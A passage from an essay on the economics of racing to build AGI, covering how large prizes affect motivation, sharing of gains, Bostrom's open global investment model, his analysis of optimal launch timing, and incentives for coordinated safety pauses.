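The second premise is that a larger share makes people try harder. Economists often assume that each doubling of someone's wealth adds the same amount to their satisfaction. On this assumption, a founder who will have $10 billion whatever happens is only 1.5 times as motivated by the prospect of $10 trillion as by the prospect of $1 trillion. If the value of money falls faster, so that another dollar is worth a quarter as much to her each time her wealth doubles, $1 trillion gives her 99 percent of the satisfaction that any fortune could add, and raising the prize to $10 trillion would barely motivate her further.

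Delay shrinks the reward further. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, $100 trillion that arrives in 500 years is worth about $2,500 today. Wealth may grow in the meantime, but a civilisation spreading through space can't expand faster than light, so its territory will eventually grow at a lower rate than the discount rate. A promise of distant galaxies should therefore hardly affect anyone who discounts the future at an ordinary rate.

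In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) similarly argues that someone who owned 10 solar systems could satisfy most personal needs as completely as someone who owned 1,000 galaxies. He adds that if one person with 1,000 galaxies gave away 0.1 percent of them, everyone alive could have 10 solar systems.

The extra trillions may matter more to pension funds than to founders, because each ordinary shareholder receives much less than a founder does. Ten trillion dollars divided among a billion people is $10,000 each, and most of them would be glad to have it.

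### Whom a vast share would still move

Some people want to be richer than everyone else, so no fixed amount is enough for them. A founder might instead want to spread her religion or fill other galaxies with happy people, and she could do ten times as much with ten times the wealth. More people may come to value very large fortunes. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, extra wealth might lose its value more slowly in future if it could buy more time to live, instead of entertainments that nobody has time for.

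An enormous prize therefore most affects people with plans for the whole future, and everyone else may dislike those plans. Today, people with different values mostly agree that health and wealth are good, because these help with almost any aim. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, argues that this agreement will probably break down as people become able to pursue their final aims directly. A life designed for the most pleasure may look very unlike one designed to satisfy a person's preferences. The essay compares this to two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 metres, but may be far apart after 100 miles. Similarly, two founders might agree on how to use their first trillion dollars but disagree strongly about how to use the rest.

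But people with such ambitions also have good reasons to share. If a founder's satisfaction grows in proportion to her resources, a guaranteed third of the future is as good to her as a one-in-three chance of all of it. If the race carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, her chance of winning safely falls to 30 percent, so the guaranteed third is better. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) suggests that rivals with different values may do better by compromising than by fighting for everything. They can gain even more if they want different things. If one wants to preserve the Earth and another wants to settle distant stars, both can have nearly everything they want. Forethought thinks some form of trade or compromise is the most likely way to reach a very good future.

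People may also want the same good thing but be unwilling to pay for it alone. Suppose each of three owners values a dollar spent on herself at 1, and a dollar that anyone spends on ending poverty at 0.5. Acting alone, each keeps her money. If all three agree to give a dollar, each gets 1.5 for the dollar she gave. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that these gains could be significant even if future people care more about themselves than about such causes.

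Bostrom's book advises starting to cooperate early, while nobody knows who will benefit most. Three companies that are level in the race don't yet know which of them will win, so each might accept a division of the gains that the eventual winner would refuse. Bostrom also proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Almost any company could endorse that principle, so agreeing on percentages would be a better test of whether it meant to share.

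### Rewards announced after the work is done

A reward can't motivate work that people finished before they heard about the reward. If a government waited until AGI existed and then raised the builders' share of future wealth from 1 to 10 percent, the extra 9 points would be a gift for work already done, though they might encourage later inventors to hope for the same treatment.

Taking a reward away afterwards is different, because builders can anticipate it. If a company hopes for $10 trillion but thinks there is an even chance that the government will take 90 percent of it, it will act as if the prize were $5.5 trillion. A promise therefore has to be believable before the work begins, and breaking it could discourage people from relying on the next one.

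The incentive argument gives governments a reason to respect shareholders' existing claim on company profits, but not to enlarge that claim later or add a legal right to distant galaxies. A new reward could still influence future work. For example, a payment announced today for proving that a system is safe could lead to research that wouldn't otherwise happen.

### Which projects a larger prize favours

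A larger prize can also make people work on the wrong thing. *R&D Competition and the Direction of Innovation* (Bryan, Lemus and Marshall, 2022) studies companies that choose between a slow, valuable project and a quick, less valuable one. In its example, a vaccine is worth 10 and a treatment for the same disease is worth 6. Whichever comes second is worth half as much, because the first has reduced the need for it. Society therefore gets a total of 13 if the vaccine comes first and 11 if the treatment does.

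Suppose a company working alone would take ten years on average to find the vaccine and five to find the treatment, and the discount rate is 5 percent a year. By their formulas, two companies can both work on the vaccine first, since neither gains by switching alone. If a third company enters, each faces a greater risk of losing the race, and all three work on the treatment instead. The expected value to society falls from about 10.1 to 9.5, even before counting the third company's costs. It would rise to 10.9 if all three worked on the vaccine first.

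Multiplying both prizes by ten wouldn't change what a fixed group of companies did, because the vaccine would still be worth more and the treatment quicker to develop. The harm in such a field, which Bryan and colleagues call "hot", comes from the new companies that the larger prizes attract.

They then estimated the effect for Covid-19 drugs in the first half of 2020, before governments began paying heavily for vaccines. A planner would have had 74 percent more companies working on vaccines and 17 percent more on new compounds. Most of the vaccine gap came from companies expecting to earn too little of a vaccine's value to society. But 10.2 percent remained even assuming companies would collect all of that value, and the researchers attribute that part to racing. These estimates therefore support paying more for vaccines specifically, and give less support to a larger reward for whatever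 product comes first.

Competition can also crowd researchers onto the most valuable problem. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, begin with two researchers and two problems. Suppose one problem is worth 150 and the other 100. A researcher working alone has a 50 percent chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same one have a 75 percent chance. If both choose the larger problem, each expects about 56, so neither switches to the smaller one, which would bring only 50. The expected value to society is then about 113, compared with 125 if they had split up.

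The researchers in this example collect the full value of what they solve, so paying them more can't correct the mistake. Hopenhayn and Squintani attribute the mistake to the lack of ownership of unsolved problems. Nobody owns a problem until it is solved, so each researcher who starts work on one ignores how this reduces the others' chances of solving it. Competition also uses up the best problems too soon, much as Barzel's farmers settled land before it was worth farming.

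Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, explain why patents and prizes may fail to correct companies' bad choices of project. To do so, a policy has to take account of inventions that companies could have pursued but didn't, and a patent office sees only what somebody invented.

For AGI, the quick project might be a powerful system that its makers barely understand, while the slow project might be one they could explain and control. A prize for the first AGI of any kind favours the quick project. Once that system was on sale, customers would have less need for the slower system, as patients with a treatment have less need for a vaccine. If the quickest design were also the easiest to control, the prize would favour the right project.

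### Secure shares for everyone

Bostrom defends private ownership of AGI mainly as a way to reduce conflict. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies would develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to people and governments around the world. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose special punitive taxes on them. He argues that the model relies on property law that people already know and trust, whereas a new international body could take years to set up.

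Ownership would also give powerful people a reason to protect the companies instead of seizing them. A country that expected to profit from an American success might be less desperate to build AGI first. Bostrom compares share ownership with a US government project, which would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States. People too poor to buy shares would have little say in either case, though he suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them.

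His model strengthens the incentive argument in one respect, since investors are more likely to act on a promise they believe. It could also weaken the race because, as he notes, an investor can buy shares in every company that might win. In the $10 trillion example, an investor with equal shares in all three companies gains nothing when one takes the lead from another, so her limit on the extra risk worth taking to save a month falls from about 5 percentage points to about 0.25, the same as society's.

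That would help only if such investors controlled the companies. Bostrom allows some shares to carry 1,000 times as many votes as others, and he notes that a few owners already control Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, although both are publicly traded. He also expects countries such as China to continue their own projects, perhaps with less urgency.

A government that promised not to impose special taxes might later find that AGI's builders would have done the same work for a tenth of the reward, and it would have given up an obvious way to recover the rest. Ordinary taxes would still spread some of the gains, as Bostrom points out.

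In the version with several companies, a leader with rivals close behind would have little chance to pause for safety. In the version with only one, the government could hold back that company's competitors or let it buy them, which would end the domestic race but create a monopoly. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions. He describes the model as close to the existing situation and offers it, without strong conviction, as an option to compare with others.

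### Lives lost to delay

If AGI could prevent deaths, delaying it would also mean that more people die. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who must decide whether to have a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence now would then lengthen the average life unless it had more than a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the highest risk at which launching would still lengthen the average life would be about 33 percent.

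These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Companies in a race are choosing between launching now and launching slightly later, so their limit is much lower. About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to about 5 million a month, or 0.06 percent of the world's population. Even if AGI ended all deaths on the day it arrived, launching a month earlier would be expected to save more lives than it took only if it raised the chance of killing everyone by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

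Waiting leads to more deaths in Bostrom's model of timing, because the model gives everyone a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, about three times the actual death rate. That raises the limit on added risk to about 0.2 percentage points for each month saved. With either death rate, the deaths avoided by finishing a month sooner don't justify adding even half a percentage point of risk.

The best delay in his model depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little. The best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. It is somewhat longer for people who value extra years less as their lives grow longer. Discounting the future also favours waiting, unless life after AGI would be so much better that impatient people would want it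 to start soon.

People would also choose different launch dates, because the old and the sick may not live to benefit from a long delay, while the young can wait for better odds. Giving extra weight to people who are badly off therefore favours an earlier launch in Bostrom's analysis.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Someone who also cared about future generations would probably accept much less risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing, while a delay would only postpone the benefits. Bostrom says in the online version that finding the best date overall would require considering other important factors too. The mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

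But in many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI becomes possible, when researchers can study the real system instead of guessing what it will be like. *Against racing to AGI* sets out a related argument for speed, that safety researchers need more capable AI both to study and to help with their work, but concludes that racing is still too dangerous.

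He warns that a badly planned pause could do more harm than good. If it came too early, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Work could also move to less careful developers, or computing power could pile up and cause a dangerous jump in progress when the pause ended.

A winner-take-all prize discourages even a well-timed pause. Suppose the three companies are level and about to finish, and there is a 60 percent chance that AGI will be safe. If one company pauses alone for six months, its chance of winning falls from 33 to 24 percent, which costs it about $900 billion. For a company that cares only about the prize, pausing alone is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of safety from 60 to at least 84 percent. If all three pause together, their chances of winning don't change, and an improvement in safety from 60 to 61 percent is enough.
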